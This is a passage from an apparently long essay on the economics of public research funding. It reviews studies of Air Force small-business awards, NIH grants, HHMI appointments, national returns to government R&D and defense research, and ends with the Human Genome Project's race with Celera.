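Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Up Military Innovation*, applied this method to the US Air Force's part of the Small Business Innovation Research program, through which federal agencies pay small firms to do research. The Air Force had traditionally held competitions for specific products, such as a durable, conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In May 2018 it also began running open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

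Both kinds of competition used the same review process. Several evaluators independently scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial prospects, and the Air Force funded the highest totals until the money ran out. One evaluator would have had difficulty rigging the result, because the scores often conflicted. In 81 percent of cases, a losing firm had beaten some winner on at least one criterion, or a winning firm had done worse than some loser. Firms that narrowly won and firms that narrowly lost also looked alike on 11 characteristics that Howell and colleagues checked.

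The main sample is 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program. Howell and colleagues followed them until January 2023, at least three years after the last awards.

| What the firm went on to get | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a specified award |
|---|---|---|
| A military contract outside the program | Up 11.4 percentage points | No significant effect |
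| Venture capital | Up 12 points | No effect |
| A patent | Up 8.9 points | Lower, but only weakly significant |
| A patent that draws on an unusually wide range of fields | Up 7 points | No effect |
| Further awards from the same program | No effect | Much more likely, but only weakly significant |

These effects are large, equal to 69 percent of the sample's average rate for military contracts and 79 percent for patents. The open awards were also smaller, at about $50,000 for three months' work, compared with $150,000 for nine months for the specified awards. Howell and colleagues caution that the estimated effect on contracts has a wide range of uncertainty, but they are confident that open awards did better than specified ones. The specified awards had been no more effective between 2003 and 2016, before the open competitions began, so the difference didn't arise because the open competitions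 drew away the good projects.

The repeat awards matter because the military can use a technology from this program only by signing a separate contract for it. Officials had long complained about firms that rely on a series of small research awards and never sell anything. The specified competitions seem to have encouraged this pattern, which is a minor form of lock-in to the same suppliers.

It's surprising that $50,000 awards had such large effects, especially since winners only had to produce a report on whether their technology was feasible and useful to the Air Force. One winner, a rocket company called Aevum, received its award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract that September, too soon for the research itself to explain the contract. Howell and colleagues think the award let firms show the military, and then investors, that a very large customer might want something they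 were already developing. If so, the open awards worked much like the early orders for integrated circuits, when the prospect of military sales led firms to invest their own money.

This limits what the study shows about acceleration. The awards probably helped existing commercial technologies reach the military sooner, and the extra patents suggest that firms also did some new work. But winning an award increased only the number of patents firms were granted, not the number they applied for, which is a little puzzling. Anduril, a military technology company, got its first government contract through an open award in 2019 and had received at least $756 million in contracts by the end of 2023. It already had venture capital behind it, so listing Anduril among the program's achievements might well give the program credit that belongs to the company's private investors.

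### Whether openness or the applicants made the difference

The open competitions attracted different firms. Of their applicants, 9.7 percent had already raised venture capital, compared with 2.3 percent in the specified competitions, and more were near San Francisco, Boston or New York. This difference alone can't explain why open winners did better than open losers, since both groups applied to the same competition. But awards of any kind might do more for startups like these, in which case the Air Force could have achieved similar results by keeping its narrow topics and recruiting more of them.

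Howell and colleagues adjusted for each firm's age, size and technology, which hardly changed the results. They also split the sample by age and found that the effects on military contracts and original patents came from the older firms, the opposite of what we would expect if young startups were responsible.

They then looked only at the specified competitions, some of which had looser topics than others. They measured how loose each topic was by using software to compare the wording of the proposals it attracted, reasoning that a looser topic would attract more varied proposals. Winning on a looser topic had a better effect on the number, originality and citations of a firm's later patents than winning on a narrow one, though the firms that applied were very similar. Winning on a narrow topic reduced patenting. The results for military contracts were similar but weaker, and there was no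 clear difference in venture capital.

The most direct test used 507 firms that had applied to a specified competition and later to an open one. Winning an open award raised their chance of a military contract by 15.1 percentage points and of an original patent by 10.7 percentage points, while winning a specified award had almost no effect. The firms chose when to switch, so they may have saved their better ideas for the open competition. That would still favor openness, because the specified topics gave them no way to propose those ideas.

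Together these tests make it quite likely that openness itself helped, though they don't rule out some role for selection. In a deliberately pessimistic calculation, Howell and colleagues found that unmeasured differences between firms could account for about half of the gap in military contracts and venture capital.

The finding counts against one kind of direction, where the funder specifies the product. The Air Force study doesn't test the approach of Vannevar Bush's wartime office, which specified the objective and usually left the method to the researchers. The Department of Energy's small-business awards are closer to that approach, with topics as broad as affordable and reliable solar technology. Howell found strong benefits from those awards in earlier work. The energy program also has more new winners, so its broad topics may not be the only reason for its success.

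The comparison is also limited because all the firms were small and most of the winning open proposals adapted something with a civilian use. Patents and venture capital are better measures of success for a firm with a commercial product than for one that has solved a problem only the Air Force has. The Air Force may still need a replacement for silver paint, and an open competition doesn't guarantee that anyone will propose one. Nearly all the firms that applied to the open competitions in 2020 were new to the program, compared with about 60 percent of recent applicants to the specified ones. That is encouraging, but the open competitions were only two years old and had had little time to build up repeat applicants.

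Congress was persuaded, and in 2022 it required every part of the Defense Department with such a program to hold at least one open competition a year.

### The price of moving a scientist

Winners of the Air Force's open competitions could mostly continue their existing work. A funder with a particular topic in mind has to get researchers to switch to it, and *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) estimated how much that costs.

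The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly lets researchers propose their own projects, but it also issues calls with money set aside for specific topics. Staff told Myers that they use these calls for topics where the agency has no active grants. Congress sometimes requests particular topics, though staff tend to broaden them. After the Zika outbreak, for example, they put a request for vaccine research into a wider call for countermeasures against dangerous pathogens.

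Myers used an algorithm that matches topics, giving more weight to rare ones, to measure how similar each call was to each scientist's earlier papers. About 140,000 scientists could have responded to a call, and each had on average about a 1 in 1,800 chance of doing so. Those who responded had usually been working on something very similar, and this similarity mattered much more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

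Because similarity and money both affect who applies, Myers could calculate how much extra money makes up for less similarity. Larger grants also attract more competitors, which discourages some applicants, so Myers estimated how many competitors each scientist would have expected and adjusted for them. Myers found that moving a scientist one standard deviation away from their usual work takes about four times the normal funding. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the abstract of an earlier draft, which put the requirement at an extra $1 million a year.

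One standard deviation is a small shift that an outsider might not notice. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would be a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and a typical one would be a DNA vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV. Getting the virologist to choose the typical project over the very similar one costs $1 million a year. At that price, moving 1,000 scientists would cost about $1 billion a year.

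Some of the cost is equipment, since a single instrument in a biomedical laboratory often costs over $100,000. The rest is expertise and preference. Myers's estimate may be somewhat high as a measure of the distance between subjects alone, because the agency issues calls on subjects that scientists have neglected, perhaps for good reasons. But it is probably the right figure for a government considering steering research, because governments have little need to pay scientists to enter a field that is already popular.

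Myers found that targeted grants were about 9 percent larger than open ones in the same field and year, and about 22 percent larger when comparing first-year awards to the same scientist. The extra money is not entirely lost, because scientists spend it on research. Before adjusting for who applied, winning a targeted grant raised the average standing of the journals a scientist published in by about 16 percent, compared with 8 percent for an open grant. After adjusting for the applicant, the project and the competition, both figures were about 7 percent. The difference between targeted and open grants was not statistically significant in either case, but its narrowing after adjustment fits Myers's explanation that targeted calls attract more productive scientists, a benefit that may more than cover the extra cost.

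That is better news for the manager of a targeted program than for the agency as a whole. Productive scientists who answer a targeted call would often have won an open grant instead, so part of the program's gain is a loss to the rest of the agency. The abstract of the 2018 draft was more cautious than the published one and described the costs and benefits of the two kinds of research as quite similar.

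Directed funding may change what scientists study only temporarily. The American Council on Science and Health's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* reports that Myers's draft suggested a lasting change would take larger sums, kept up over time. A single grant may therefore fund a few years of work on a topic without steering the field.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) suggests that changing fields hurts people's prospects even at the start of a doctorate, so recruiting them before they have a specialty may not be an easy way to save money. Applicants to doctoral programs do worse if they are switching disciplines, and those who get in are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field seems to remove about three-quarters of the penalty at admission. Some of the difficulty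 of moving people therefore comes from the judgments of those already in the field, and a funder might be able to reduce that part more cheaply than by quadrupling grants.

### Patents from open grants

Most NIH funding is more diffuse than directed. Congress gives money to institutes that mostly correspond to diseases or parts of the body, such as the National Cancer Institute. Scientists propose their own projects, and panels organized by scientific subject score the proposals. Each institute then funds its proposals in order of rank until its budget runs out.

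Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used this rule to study how the grants affect private companies. They looked at proposals within 25 places of each institute's cutoff. If luck alone decided which of these won, then on average half of the proposals in a field such as cell signaling in cancer would be funded. A field with seven out of ten funded would have had a windfall, and three out of ten would be a shortfall. Windfalls in one year didn't predict the field's funding in the years before or after, which suggests they were luck and not a sign that the field was becoming more promising.

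An extra $10 million for a field led to 2.7 more patents by private companies. The estimate is rather imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to just over five. A simpler method, which adjusts for trends in each disease and each science but doesn't depend on luck, gave a more precise estimate of 3.2.

To check for crowding out, Azoulay and colleagues counted every company patent in related areas of science, including those that cited no NIH research. With complete crowding out, this total wouldn't have risen. It rose by slightly more than the number of patents that cited the funded research directly, so the grants did not, on balance, displace private invention in the same field. Some companies may still have cut back, but if so, others more than made up for it.

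Over half of the additional patents were mainly for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. $10 million produced 2.2 patents for other diseases and 1.4 for the institute's own, though these are separate estimates and don't sum to 2.7. Much of the research concerns basic processes, such as cell division, that matter in many illnesses. Funding a disease institute therefore steers invention only loosely, and an evaluation limited to the institute's own disease would miss more than half of the benefit. The study didn't estimate the effects of open and directed grants separately, so its results don't show that open grants produce more spillovers.

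Each additional patent on a drug that had reached late-stage trials or approval required about $125 million in funding. Even twenty years after an award, fewer than 5 percent of grants had contributed to research cited in a patent on an approved drug.

### Choosing people instead of projects

Scientists choose the topic of an NIH grant, but the grant still pays for a specific project with expected results. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the agency to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised dropping the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all the money into the third project anyway and later shared a Nobel Prize for the result. He has said that his funding would have ended if the project had failed.

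The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit, gives scientists more room to take such risks. It chooses people and lets them change projects whenever they like. Appointments typically last five years, and the institute usually renews them at least once. The first review is lenient, and scientists who lose their appointment get two more years of funding while they look for other support. An ordinary NIH grant typically ran for three to five years, and renewal depended heavily on results.

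*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The comparison gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the appointees in publications, funding, field and career stage.

The appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent, and the number in the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. Appointees also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. They took up newer topics and moved further from their earlier ones. This pattern would be expected if they were taking more risks. If the institute had only picked people who were about to become more successful, their failures should not have increased.

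The comparison is still weaker than the Air Force one. The institute kept no numerical scores, so Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso couldn't compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. Its judges may have seen promise that doesn't show up in a publication list. The appointees also received generous budgets, prestige, expert criticism and probably better students. Any of these might have helped, and the study can't fully separate their effects from that of the freedom to change course. But NIH reviewers gave the appointees' later proposals worse scores than the prizewinners' proposals, which is consistent with the appointees' work having become riskier.

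If freedom does explain much of the result, it also makes funding less useful for steering research. The scientists changed direction a good deal, but the institute didn't choose their new directions.

### A smaller National Institutes of Health

In 2025 Azoulay, Clancy and two colleagues asked what might be missing if the NIH had been 40 percent smaller. Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that they used review scores to identify the bottom 40 percent of grants from 1980 to 2007, then looked for links between these "at-risk" grants and new drugs.

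The share of drugs linked to at-risk grants depends greatly on what counts as a link. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* reports that US regulators approved 557 drugs of the relevant type between 2000 and 2023. Of these, 51.4 percent have a patent that cites at least one paper from an at-risk grant. For 11.7 percent, at-risk research makes up at least a quarter of the citations. Only 14 drugs, or 2.5 percent, have patents that directly acknowledge support from an at-risk grant.

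None of these figures estimates how many drugs would not exist without the at-risk grants, because a patent can cite a paper for many reasons and a company might have developed the drug without it. The largest figure is also less striking than it looks. Only 59.4 percent of the drugs cite any NIH research, so about 87 percent of those cite some from the bottom 40 percent of grants. The same share would result if each of those drugs cited four NIH papers chosen at random and two in five NIH papers came from at-risk grants.

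The same calculation suggests that drug companies may use research from low-ranked grants about as much as research from high-ranked ones. If so, expert reviewers can't predict very well which projects will be useful for medicine, at least among those good enough to fund. That would support spreading money widely, as Arrow recommended for the early stages of research. It would also be hard to aim cuts at the least useful work.

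On the other hand, the links may understate the effect of a cut. The study leaves out grants after 2007, drugs made from large biological molecules, and research that influenced a drug only through a later paper. A smaller agency would also have trained fewer scientists.

### Why these results don't settle the case for megaprojects

The Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, enough for some 440,000 of the Air Force's open awards. This difference in size matters because all the studies except the last estimate what happens when a few more people get money and everything else stays the same. Myers's model assumes that no single scientist's choice affects anyone else. A program that hired a tenth of a field would raise wages and leave other projects short of staff, as Goolsbee described. It might also make it easier for scientists to change fields, because they would have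 colleagues, journals and jobs waiting for them in the new one.

The studies also include almost no projects that only work as one large system, such as radar and the Moon rockets, and the case for central direction is strongest for these. No small firm would have proposed one piece of a Moon rocket unless someone had already decided to build the rest. Howell and colleagues suggest that open competitions work best for technologies that have interchangeable parts and a wide civilian market, and they name nuclear submarines and fighter jets as examples of the opposite.

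Researchers also couldn't apply regression discontinuity directly to a megaproject, because there is usually only one and so no near-loser to compare it with. Like the county comparisons, the method would miss benefits that reach everyone. The timescales also differ. Howell and colleagues followed firms for three to five years, while American factories took several decades to reorganize around electric motors.

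The results are more useful for contracting and staffing decisions inside a large program. The Air Force study suggests describing the problem and letting contractors propose the product, at least for parts that don't have to fit closely with others. Myers's estimate implies that a program that needs experts from even a neighboring specialty should expect to pay them several times the usual grant, and to keep paying to retain them.

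## Effects of public research spending on the whole economy

Comparisons between counties or firms miss gains that everyone shares, so economists have to look for those gains in the productivity of the whole country. This also avoids having to decide who deserves credit, because reassigning credit doesn't change national productivity.

The drawback of studying the whole economy is a shortage of data. Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, points out that the United States provides only about 70 years of figures, while a study of firms can have thousands of observations. Research budgets also respond to the economy, so a simple correlation between budgets and growth could mislead.

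### A study of unexpected budget changes

In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised December 2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens tried to isolate budget changes unrelated to the state of the economy. They collected the research budgets that Congress approved for the Defense Department, the Department of Energy, NASA, the NIH and the National Science Foundation, which together account for about 90 percent of federal research spending. They used approved budgets instead of actual spending because agencies take years to spend the money, and firms can anticipate the spending.

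They found 257 large changes, meaning a rise of at least 5 percent or a cut of at least 2.5 percent in a year. They read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to learn why Congress made each one. They excluded 46 that Congress made in response to economic conditions, such as the extra NIH money in the 2009 stimulus. Most of the others had a specific long-term goal, such as catching up with the Soviet Union in space or reducing deaths from cancer.

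Fieldhouse and Mertens used quarterly data from 1948 to 2021 to estimate what happened to the economy over the 15 years after each change. But Congress may spend more on a field because it is about to advance anyway. Clancy notes that Sputnik showed Americans both that they were behind and that spaceflight was feasible. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore adjusted for stock prices in high-tech, manufacturing and health companies, which should rise when investors expect new technology. This can only partly solve the problem, since investors may not see 15 years ahead.

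The main result is that when nondefense research budgets rose enough to increase the government's research capital by 1 percent, total factor productivity in the business sector hardly changed for several years, then climbed slowly to about 0.2 percent above its expected level. Research capital is the accumulated value of past research spending, minus about 16 percent a year as it goes out of date. The productivity increase is statistically clear only after 8 to 15 years. Part of the delay is administrative, because research capital peaked 8 to 10 years after Congress approved the money.

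Other measures rose in a plausible order. The number of researchers was up to 0.5 percent higher three to eight years after the budget increase, and the number of new doctorates in science and engineering was more than 1 percent higher after about ten years. An index of patents, weighted by how the stock market reacted to them, rose between the seventh and thirteenth years. The supply of researchers thus seems to grow, though slowly, whereas Goolsbee had argued that public money mostly raises the wages of existing researchers.

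The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Adjusting for further influences, such as other government spending or the price of research, produced 15-year estimates ranging from 0.12 to 0.41 percent. Without the late 1950s and early 1960s, the result is only marginally significant. There are also fewer than five separate 15-year periods between 1948 and 2021, so even a careful method must rely on little data.

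### What the estimate implies for returns

Some of the 0.2 percent productivity increase came from schools, roads and utilities. For each extra dollar of nondefense research capital, the value of these public structures rose by up to $1.46, mostly because state and local governments built more. Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that federal grants paid for some university buildings and that a growing economy needed more infrastructure. After they removed the likely effect of infrastructure on productivity, a 1 percent rise in government research capital raised productivity by 0.11 percent, an elasticity of 0.11.

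Suppose an economy produces $10 trillion a year and the government's research capital is 6 percent of that, about the postwar average, or $600 billion. Raising it by 1 percent costs $6 billion. With an elasticity of 0.11, output then rises by 0.11 percent, or $11 billion a year, a return of about 180 percent a year. Replacing the part of the added research that goes out of date costs about $1 billion a year. Only about half of research capital is nondefense, so the same $6 billion is a 2 percent increase in nondefense capital, and the elasticity for nondefense capital alone is about 0.06.

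Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate the return at 140 to 210 percent. They compare this with an earlier estimate of 55 percent for private research, including benefits to other firms. One likely reason for the gap is that 34 cents of each federal nondefense research dollar goes to basic research, compared with 6 cents of each private dollar. Nelson and Arrow had argued that firms would neglect basic research the most.

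These returns are averages for small changes in spending over seven decades, and they would probably fall if the government expanded research so quickly that it ran short of good researchers. They also depend on how fast research goes out of date, which is hard to measure. The elasticity would be 0.18 if research never went out of date and 0.09 if it went out of date twice as fast as the official statistics assume.

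In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) applied their estimates to the CHIPS and Science Act. They projected that productivity would be 0.2 to 0.4 percent higher after seven years or more if Congress provided all the research money the act authorized.

### The same question asked of firms

In *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth*, Dyèvre (2024) looked for these benefits in individual American firms from 1950 to 2020. Dyèvre used patents to measure how closely each firm's technologies matched those of each federal agency. When a war or the space race raised an agency's budget, firms working on similar technologies should have gained more than others. A second method used the patent office's random assignment of applications to examiners, some of whom are more lenient than others. This assignment changes which inventions other firms see, for reasons unrelated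 to the inventions' quality.

Dyèvre found that a 1 percent fall in the public research relevant to a firm reduced its productivity growth by 0.03 to 0.08 percent. Small firms were the most affected, and public research had spillovers at least twice as large as those of private research. But in a draft from five months earlier, the effect was 0.17 percent, so the size of the effect is still quite unsettled.

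Dyèvre attributes a third of the postwar slowdown in American productivity growth to the decline in public research, while Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute a fifth to a quarter. Their methods have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement more persuasive. Dyèvre uses far more data but can miss firms that benefit from research in fields distant from their own.

### The disagreement over defense research

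Fieldhouse and Mertens could not establish whether defense research helps productivity in the long run. Productivity rose between two and eight years after an increase in defense research budgets but later fell back, and the estimates are very imprecise.

In *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending*, Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025) got a more favorable result from data going back to 1890. They studied news about military spending in general, most of it connected with wars. Output rose immediately, slowed as the spending fell back, and then rose again after more than eight years, this time along with productivity. Over 15 years, each extra dollar of government spending added between $1.70 and $2 to output.

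Antolin-Diaz and Surico credit research for the later gains, because it was the only kind of public spending still clearly higher ten years after the news. They also looked at unusual increases in public research spending, in war and peace. These increases coincide with the Manhattan Project, the Moon program and President Reagan's missile defense program, and the gains in output and productivity that followed lasted even longer.

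Research budgets may not fully explain the long-run gains from military spending that Antolin-Diaz and Surico find. The gains remain if any two of the First World War, the Second World War and the Korean War are excluded, but disappear if all three are. They therefore appear even when Korea is the only one of the three included, yet Antolin-Diaz and Surico report that the Korean War did not bring a large increase in defense research. Military purchases may have contributed, since the Korean War also brought IBM into computers.

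These results need not contradict Field's finding that wartime mobilization hurt manufacturing productivity. Field compared 1941 with 1948, and most of the gains that Antolin-Diaz and Surico found take longer to appear.

In *The intellectual spoils of war?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025) used data on industries in several rich countries and on firms in France. They found that defense research led firms to do more research of their own, which then raised productivity. Clancy calculates from their results that a permanent 1 percent increase in defense research for an industry raises its productivity by 0.08 percent in the long run.

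| Study | What changed | Data | Long-run effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | US defense research budgets | US, 1948–2021 | Unclear |
| Antolin-Diaz and Surico | US military spending of all kinds | US, 1890–2015 | Positive, mostly after eight years |
| Moretti and colleagues | Defense research by industry or firm | Several rich countries | Positive |

The disagreement has several possible explanations. Defense research is often secret, which slows its spread to other firms, as happened under the wartime patent secrecy orders. Defense research is also less basic. When its budgets rose, up to 66 cents of each extra dollar went to developing products, while up to 32 cents of each extra nondefense dollar went to basic research, which also stayed higher for longer. Either difference could make the benefits of defense research smaller, or delay them beyond the 15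 years that Fieldhouse and Mertens could observe.

Moretti and colleagues' estimate may also include some nondefense research. Clancy notes that defense and nondefense research spending tend to rise together in the study's data, with a correlation of 0.29, and that Moretti and colleagues did not separate them.

The conflict may be due mostly to imprecise estimates. When Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated the effects of defense and nondefense research separately, the elasticity for defense was about zero, with a plausible range from −0.22 to 0.39. The effect that Moretti and colleagues found is well within that range. Nondefense research capital also rose by up to 93 cents for each extra dollar of defense research capital after a budget increase. By Fieldhouse and Mertens's own estimates, that nondefense research alone should have raised productivity, but they found no lasting rise. This suggests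 that their defense estimates are too noisy to be strong evidence for or against an effect.

### Whether public money displaces private research

Most evidence suggests that public research does not displace an equal amount of private research. If it did, total research and productivity would probably not rise much. Fornaro (2026), in *The impact of R&D policies*, reviewed about 20 years of studies and concluded that subsidies and tax breaks both lead firms to do more research. The effects on productivity are less certain and can take a long time to appear.

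Moretti and colleagues found that a 10 percent increase in government-financed research in an industry or firm raised privately financed research there by 5 to 6 percent. If the government paid for $20 million of research in an industry and firms paid for $100 million, another $2 million from the government would lead firms to spend $5 million to $6 million more. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries.

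Fieldhouse and Mertens found less crowding in. For each extra dollar of nondefense research capital, private research capital rose by at most 20 cents. For each extra dollar of defense research capital, it was up to 85 cents higher around the fifth year, but eventually fell to as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been.

Antolin-Diaz and Surico found the opposite pattern after military spending. Private investment and patenting fell at first and were higher only after about five years. The difference is probably due to what the government was buying. In a war, the government takes over factories and workers of all kinds, while a defense research contract may encourage a company to invest some of its own money. After increases in public research spending, the initial fall in investment was smaller and the fall in patents was not statistically significant.

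### The puzzle of NASA

Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates imply a long-run gain of over $7 for each dollar spent on nondefense research. NASA received the largest share of the extra dollars when nondefense research budgets rose, but Kantor and Whalley found no measurable productivity gains from the space race and only about 30 cents of output per dollar spent.

Fieldhouse and Mertens found that productivity rose by about 0.2 percent both when they left NASA out and when they used only NASA's budget changes, though the gains from NASA came later. Their overall finding therefore doesn't depend on NASA, but the result for NASA alone still seems to contradict Kantor and Whalley's findings.

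Delayed benefits can't explain the contradiction. NASA's budget grew fastest in the early 1960s, so gains that take 15 years should have appeared by about 1980, before Kantor and Whalley's data end in 1992.

A better explanation is that the gains occurred outside manufacturing, the only sector Kantor and Whalley studied. Airlines, telephone companies and banks could have gained from satellites or cheaper electronics. Kantor and Whalley's finding that national effects were about the same as local ones, even after allowing for workers who moved, also covers only manufacturing. Economists could test this explanation by estimating separately how changes in NASA's budget affected productivity in manufacturing and in services.

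The gains may also have come as lower prices, which would largely not show up in Kantor and Whalley's measure of productivity. Researchers could test this too, at least for electronics, by counting circuits or adjusting for their performance instead of adding up sales.

Alternatively, the gains may have come from parts of NASA's budget that Kantor and Whalley left out, such as university research or later projects like the International Space Station. Fieldhouse and Mertens could separately estimate the effects of changes in NASA's later budgets, but those changes were smaller, so the estimates would be imprecise.

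The national result for NASA could be partly a coincidence. NASA had only one enormous expansion, and anything else that raised productivity over the following 15 years could look like an effect of it. More national data won't settle this, and statistical adjustments help only with influences that economists have measured. Dyèvre's method can test the result indirectly by checking whether the firms closest to NASA's technologies became more productive than other firms when the agency's budget grew.

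Until someone runs these tests, it is safer to rely on the estimates that leave NASA out. The elasticity is still 0.11, but its plausible range widens from 0.09–0.15 to 0.08–0.20. If defense research is also estimated separately, the range widens enough to include zero.

### Speed, direction and the type of funding

National productivity figures do not measure which direction a technology takes. If two reactor designs produce electricity at the same cost, productivity is the same whichever one the country builds. A program could therefore steer a technology for decades without affecting these estimates.

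The figures also can't show whether public research brings inventions forward or adds ones that nobody else would have made. If it only brings them forward, productivity should rise above its normal path, then return to it once others would have made the same inventions. Antolin-Diaz and Surico found tentative signs that the gains fade after 15 years, but warn that their data can't separate permanent effects from very persistent ones.

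These studies also don't compare directed programs with diffuse funding. Dividing research into defense and nondefense doesn't separate the two, because the nondefense total combines Apollo, a civilian program about as directed as any, with NIH grants for projects that scientists proposed themselves.

The closest thing to a comparison is *The Public Origins of American Innovation* (Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), which examines privately owned patents from government-funded research. These patents were about 2 percent of the total but explain roughly 20 percent of medium-term fluctuations in productivity and output growth. Fieldhouse and Mertens report that, in an earlier version of this work, spillovers were largest for patents funded by the NIH and the National Science Foundation, followed by the Department of Energy and NASA.

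In that ordering, the agencies that mostly let researchers choose their own projects rank higher. But they also fund more basic research, which could explain their higher rank instead. Since NASA's contractors often didn't own their inventions, a study of privately owned patents also leaves out many of NASA's results.

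## The Human Genome Project and its private rival

Unlike most megaprojects, the Human Genome Project had a close rival to compare it with. Eight years after governments began paying to sequence all of human DNA, a private company, Celera, set out to do the same with a faster method. The two announced rough versions of the sequence on the same day in June 2000.

The human genome is about 3 billion chemical letters long, and sequencing it means working out their order. *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that many biologists opposed the project. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore estimated that it would take 100 years. At a Senate hearing in 1990, the microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that the project was unnecessary because individual researchers would sequence the genome anyway through their usual work. Others expected the project to crowd out their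 own grants, so NIH set up a separate center for it with its own budget from Congress.

### From 1990 to the finished sequence

The project officially began in October 1990. Researchers spent the first years mapping the chromosomes and sequencing simpler organisms such as yeast. Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson recall in *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project* that two leading scientists asked in 1994 to start sequencing human DNA on a large scale, at least two years before NIH had expected to pay for it. NIH funded pilot projects instead. By the spring of 1998, the public laboratories had finished only about 5 percent of the sequence.

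Craig Venter formed Celera in May 1998 and promised to sequence the whole genome within three years. The public laboratories broke the genome into pieces about 150,000 letters long, worked out where each piece belonged, and then sequenced them one by one. Celera skipped the mapping and broke up all the DNA at random, read the fragments, and used a very large computer to put them back in order.

The public project then changed its schedule twice.

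| Date of the plan | Rough draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | None | 2005 |
| Autumn 1998 | End of 2001 | End of 2003 |
| March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 at the latest |
| What happened | June 2000 | April 2003 |

Celera began sequencing human DNA in September 1999 and had assembled its version nine months later. Celera and the public project both published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped there, while the public laboratories spent two more years closing gaps and correcting errors.

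The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which ran NIH's share of the project, estimates that the public draft cost about $300 million worldwide and the finishing another $150 million. Mapping and other early work bring the cost of the first sequence to between $500 million and $1 billion. The better-known $3 billion was the original budget for the whole American program, which ended up costing $2.7 billion. The Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* notes that the money also paid for studies of other organisms, new technology and research on ethics.

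Celera had $300 million in private funding, according to miniPCR's educational summary *The Human Genome Project*. If that figure is right, the public and private drafts cost about the same. Comparing Celera's funding with the $3 billion would be misleading.

### How much time each side saved

Celera's entry probably does not explain why the public project finished in 2003 instead of 2005. Goodman reports in *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* that project leaders had described the work as two years ahead of schedule as early as 1995. NHGRI had also invited applications for full-scale sequencing in January 1998, four months before Celera existed. Francis Collins, the institute's director, admitted that the private plans had a "crystallizing effect" but said the public project would keep to the new date even if Celera dropped out. Collins had an interest in saying so, and many people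 in private companies did not believe him, but the earlier announcements support his claim.

Celera probably had more influence on the draft. The public project had intended to release only near-perfect sequence. Guyer and colleagues, who were on the NIH side, write that Celera's announcement "caught the public project off guard". The public laboratories spent that summer testing whether a rougher version would be useful, and the draft entered the plan in the autumn. When the project made the draft's target date earlier again in March 1999, NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project* credited experience from the pilots. Progress Educational Trust's *Human genome project ahead of schedule* reported that some researchers thought the race had also contributed.

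The 1998 plan suggests roughly how much time the draft saved. It called for a third of the sequence to be finished by the end of 2001 and the rest by the end of 2003, so half would have been finished around the middle of 2002. The public laboratories had a draft of 85 percent by June 2000. The draft may therefore have given researchers a typical gene about two years sooner, though in a less accurate form. Two years is probably an upper limit, because the laboratories could have finished more of the sequence by then if they had not been producing a draft.

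It is harder to estimate how much time the public program saved. Suppose first that governments had stopped in 1998. Celera would probably still have produced a draft by about 2001, as it had promised. BioProcess Online's *Human genome sequence declared finished at White House ceremony* (2000) reported wide agreement that public data had helped Celera finish so soon, so the company might have taken longer than it did. Incyte, another company, had also announced plans to sequence the genome. So the last two years of public work saved little time in producing a draft.

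But Celera might not have existed in 1998 without the government program, which helped to create it. Unlike the rivals in the simple model of waiting times, the two projects depended heavily on each other. Issues in Science and Technology reports that the Department of Energy provided some of the initial funding for what became Celera's effort, and that many scientists from the public project joined or advised the company. Celera's parent company also made the automated sequencing machines that both sides used. In the White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England* (2000), Venter says that the parent company invested more than $1 billion in Celera and these machines, and that public investment in science drove some of this spending.

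Celera therefore shows what a company could do after eight years of public work, but it is poor evidence of what would have happened without that work. The public program may have brought the draft forward by several years, but we can't reliably estimate how many from the history of the race. Celera didn't try to produce a finished sequence, so that part of the public program has no private comparison.

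### Open data and Celera's genes

The public project and Celera had different rules for sharing data. In 1996 the heads of the largest public laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post new sequence on the internet within 24 hours, replacing an American policy that allowed six months. Celera let academics use its data free for noncommercial research but barred them from redistributing it. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a license.

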